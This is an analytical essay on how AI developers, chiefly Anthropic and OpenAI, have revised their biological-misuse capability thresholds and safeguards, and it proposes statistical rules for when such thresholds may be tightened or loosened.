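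**Changing the safeguards** calls for evidence about how well they work and what burdens they impose. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely than theft to make this possible. The argument is relevant, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it had to meet the standard for Claude Opus 4.

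### What a null trial can change

In the Active Site trial, models from mid-2025 did not clearly raise the share of novices who completed the core sequence. This result is not a reason for a developer to raise its threshold for helping novices, because the trial measured how much those models helped, not how much help would be dangerous. If the models helped very little, they were below the existing threshold.

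The result is relevant to the test because novices with similar models had outscored experts on written virology questions. A developer could reasonably give less weight to a pass on such questions, or add a test of the cloning designs that the 2025 models got wrong. But it would be unreasonable to ignore passes by newer models, which no longer make several of those mistakes.

The internet-only group's success rate, on the other hand, can justify moving a threshold. If *T* is the number of extra successful attacks a year that a society tolerates, *n* the number of attempts and *p*₀ the chance of success without the model, then the margin is

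*R* = 1 + *T* / (*n* × *p*₀).

With *T* = 0.01, *n* = 20 and *p*₀ = 0.1%, the margin is 1.5. Suppose the developer arrived at 0.1% partly by assuming, as the trial's planners did, that 18.8% of novices could do the laboratory work alone. In the trial, only 5 of 76 (6.6%) did, which would lower *p*₀ to about 0.035% and raise the margin to 2.4. However, that result is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%, so the margin could be between 1.7 and 4.1. A cautious developer would raise it to 1.7 at most. If the developer had stated the margin as extra successes per attempt, it would have no reason to change it.

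### Anthropic's revisions of 2024 and 2025

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives reasons for most of the company's revisions. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict. It also changed its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a checkpoint that only prompts more testing, because it had concluded that this ability, at the level it first considered, didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards. That conclusion is the right kind of reason to move a threshold, but the changelog doesn't include the evidence for it.

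Other changes relaxed requirements that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six. It had also not designed its tests in one domain to establish the required sixfold scaling buffer, and it dropped the figure. Both changes have believable explanations, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could predict the buffer with confidence. But a developer that relaxes each requirement it misses will always appear to comply, so outsiders have reason to want evidence beyond the developer's own explanation.

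A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the new version left almost nothing predefined and that Anthropic had substantially changed the ASL-3 threshold without explaining why. The 2023 wording covered any substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, while the 2024 wording covered significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The changelog's list of notable changes gives no reason for the difference, which supports the second objection.

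In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons. It wanted to clarify which abilities would need more than ASL-3 safeguards. No new finding prompted this, but adding a higher threshold needs little evidence because it removes no protection.

The same update, however, dropped a promise. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic had committed in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but that the policy in force when it released Claude Opus 4 contained no public definition. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what "define" means. The policy did describe the abilities that would take a model beyond ASL-3, so Anthropic could test for them. But as Williams and Freund observe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the matching safeguards were never clearly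 defined. Anthropic dropped the promise on the grounds that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels. That argument is about how to organize a policy and doesn't explain why the safeguards could wait.

### OpenAI's move to two levels

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its four tiers with two, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this as streamlining, because each remaining level has its own commitment. High requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical also requires them during development. OpenAI cites no test result or new estimate of the danger to support the change.

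Administrative convenience explains the change better than evidence does, but the change did little harm. OpenAI could already release models rated Medium, so abolishing that tier removed no safeguard. But it also removed a public label for models that meaningfully helped experts but not novices. OpenAI partly restored that label in 2026, when it included "minor uplift" for experts in the lowest tier of its governance framework.

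The same revision introduced five criteria for deciding which dangers OpenAI tracks, including that the risk must be measurable. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological threats into a research category without tiers. Requiring measurability makes a framework easier to apply, but a danger can be serious even if it is hard to measure. The revision also added the marginal risk clause, which OpenAI presents as a response to a changing landscape. The clause changes only the safeguards, not the threshold.

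### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept the existing safeguards for models that help novices but turned many of the stronger safeguards planned for later models into industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that its biological tests had entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which models passed most quick tests but a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. The second was that the political climate had turned against regulation, and the third was that one company could not meet the highest requirements alone.

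Ambiguous results justify improving the tests or acting with caution, as Anthropic did in 2025, but not making safeguards depend on other companies. Anthropic cites the ambiguity mainly to explain why its findings failed to persuade governments and rivals to act.

The difficulty of the safeguards is relevant evidence, but Anthropic's main example concerns a different security level from the one it changed. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic moved the less demanding Level 4 into its industry recommendations. Level 4 may also be very expensive, but a finding about Level 5 doesn't establish that.

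The best argument for the rewrite is that a company has a strong reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so forces it to pause. Williams and Freund include this among Anthropic's justifications, and they conclude that admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't honor. But they also worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, that rivals will weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic will still largely grade itself. They note that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation.

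Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. That is true, but it shows only that Anthropic was allowed to make the change. Anthropic had reasons of both convenience and principle to rewrite the policy, and the published evidence can't show which motivated it.

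### The novel-weapons threshold

Version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026, is the clearest case of moving a threshold, because Anthropic did not change the safeguards attached to it. The table compares Version 3.3's wording with that of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

| Element | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | for example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | a "well-resourced team" | easier to reach |
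| What the model does | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | harder |
| How much of the work | create or obtain, and deploy | the whole job, from design to deployment | harder |
| Compared with what | not stated | the best AI models of 2023 | clearer |
| With what harm | "far beyond" COVID-19 | comparable to COVID-19 or worse | easier |

In its changelog, Anthropic says the update "revises" the threshold to track the threat better. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the first under the new wording, Anthropic calls the change a "clarification" and says its earlier arguments for placing models below the threshold would still work.

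Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, says the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and the change weakens the policy. He argues that a shortage of world-class virologists is only one of many barriers, and that a state might succeed with a group of second-tier virologists. He can see why someone might prefer the new position, but he objects to presenting it as a clarification.

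Mowshowitz goes too far in calling the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross. A model that replaced a specialist on a weapon as harmful as COVID-19, but no worse, would cross the new threshold and not the old one. But he is probably right that models will usually cross the new threshold later, because a model is likely to give experts significant help well before it can replace them.

The history supports part of each account. Anthropic had placed Claude Mythos Preview below the old threshold because it was weak at open-ended reasoning, strategic judgment and sorting good hypotheses from bad. A model with these weaknesses can't replace a specialist, but it could still help one a great deal. Anthropic therefore seems to have been applying something like the new test already, and to have revised the wording to match its practice instead of changing the practice.

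The difference in wording mattered for Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran only automated tests on it because it judged the model less capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledged uncertainty about how far Opus 4.8 might speed up attackers who already had expertise, a kind of help the old wording covered and the new wording largely leaves out. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that failing to reach the new threshold doesn't show whether the model had reached the old one. The comparison with Mythos Preview only partly answers this objection, because Opus 4.8 scored higher on parts of two tests.

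The change gave Anthropic little immediate freedom, since its own planned safeguards stayed the same. But Anthropic must discuss in its risk reports whether it meets the industry-wide recommendations for each threshold it has crossed, and for novel weapons these probably include security at about Level 4. Crossing the threshold later postpones any admission that it falls short. Anthropic has published no evidence that scarce specialists are the primary barrier, so outsiders can't tell whether it revised the threshold because it understood the threat better or because it would benefit from the delay. It could have settled much of the dispute by assessing Opus 4.8 under both wordings.

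### Expert uplift before novice uplift

Some critics of novice trials want developers to first measure how much a model helps experts. Experts can use a new model more effectively, so they probably benefit before novices do. By the time a trial finds that novices can finish a difficult procedure, experts may have had dangerous help for years. Some past attackers also had training, including members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

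The main objection is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, the United States would have about 300 such people among 300 million residents, but 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. An expert's attempt would have to be 1,500 times as dangerous as a novice's for the two groups to pose equal risk. It might be, since Righetti estimates that most of the existing risk comes from biologists with doctorates.

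But a threshold is about added risk, and by the same estimate most of that comes from novices. In Righetti's scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, while the biologists' success rate only doubles. If the biologists make no more attempts than before, they add at most 0.15 of the 0.85 percentage points, so less skilled people account for more than four-fifths of the increase. Expert uplift is therefore more useful as an early warning than as a replacement for the novice threshold. It also shouldn't trigger heavy restrictions, because almost any good research tool helps experts.

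Experts differ so much that a trial with two groups would need many of them. Instead, each expert could do two matched tasks, one with the model and one without, and half the experts would use the model first. If experts' scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.7, 15 experts would give about as precise an estimate as 100 divided into two groups. However, experts who use the model first may carry what they learned into the second task, which would make uplift look smaller.

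### Warning levels and if-then rules

Nobody can ethically test whether a model enables a team to build and release a novel weapon. A developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed such a threshold, but can conclude that it hasn't by identifying one missing ability. This makes "not crossed" the more likely finding even when everyone is honest. Anthropic extended its biological safeguards with Fable 5 even though it judged the model to be below the novel-weapons threshold and no rule agreed in advance required the extension.

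One remedy is to add warning levels that a model reaches when it removes a specific bottleneck. A developer could measure how long a step takes, or how much expert correction it needs. Anthropic already collects such figures. In its exercises with specialists, graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. A warning level of 10 days would have separated the two models and required a response.

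Removing one bottleneck may make no difference if another still stops almost everyone, so these levels would raise many false alarms. Those are tolerable if the response is modest, such as a larger trial or closer monitoring. A public list of bottlenecks could also guide attackers, so the developer would have to give the details to an independent body instead of publishing them. Anthropic accepts the general idea for automated AI research, writing in its policy that earlier and more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible". Google's new lower tier is a partial precedent, but Google defines it by less severe harm, not by a removed bottleneck.

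RAND has proposed thresholds for a different kind of system, specialized biological software. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026) links hazardous capabilities of these tools to policy responses, in the form "if a tool can do this, then take these steps". Berke, Haydon and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties guardrails to specific advances in such tools, and that current governance can't respond in near real time. Their December report addresses public as well as private decision-makers, so the response need not depend on one company's policy.

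Thresholds of this kind suit tools used mostly by specialists, because comparing novices with and without such a tool would reveal little. But a rule based only on what a tool can do has no baseline, so it might restrict software that adds nothing to older methods. Comparing each new tool with the best earlier one would fix that, provided the same earlier tool is used every year.

### A revision rule written in advance

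A developer could publish the conditions for every kind of revision before it knows which models they will affect. The table gives an example for a threshold on helping novices, using illustrative numbers, including a margin of 2.

| Change | Enough to tighten | Needed to loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassify a model | an estimated chance above 5% that it at least doubles novices' success | a trial whose one-sided 99% upper limit for the risk ratio is below 2 |
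| Change the test | one dangerous ability that the old test missed | results from both tests on the same three models, with the stricter verdict standing if they disagree |
| Move the threshold | one credible new estimate of attempts, harm or defenses | two independent estimates, then verdicts under both wordings for a year |
| Change the safeguards | one reliable way around them | outside testers find that the lighter version still stops serious misuse |

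The trial has to use the model in question, or one that scores at least as high on every proxy test. The Active Site trial would fail both requirements for a current model, because it used older models and its upper limit was above 2. If 6.6% of novices succeeded without help, a trial would need about 600 people per group to have an 80% chance of meeting the 99% condition for a model with no effect. If 30% succeeded, about 100 per group would be enough, so the developer should choose a task of moderate difficulty.

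Between the two conditions, the model stays in its current tier. Without a gap, each noisy new estimate could move it back and forth.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Under a stricter rule, the officer could tighten a threshold immediately and explain afterwards. Before loosening one, the company would have to give the evidence to outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, then publish their opinion and the old and new wording 60 days ahead. It would also keep the old threshold for any model already in testing.

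Loosening a threshold should require more evidence than tightening it, because a missed hazard does far more harm than a false alarm and can be harder to reverse. A developer can restore a filter but can't recall published weights or advice that an attacker has already received. The developer also benefits from loosening and can keep running trials until one supports it. Suppose a model's true uplift is exactly at the margin, and the developer runs five independent trials and loosens the threshold if any one rules out the margin at the 5% level. The chance of wrongly loosening it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If each trial is tested at the 1% level instead, the chance is about 5%.

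The rule states what result would reverse a decision, which limits the risk that thresholds only ever get stricter and burden biologists. The developer should also have to submit every emergency tightening to the same outside reviewers within a year, and withdraw it if the reviewers find that the original reason was mistaken.
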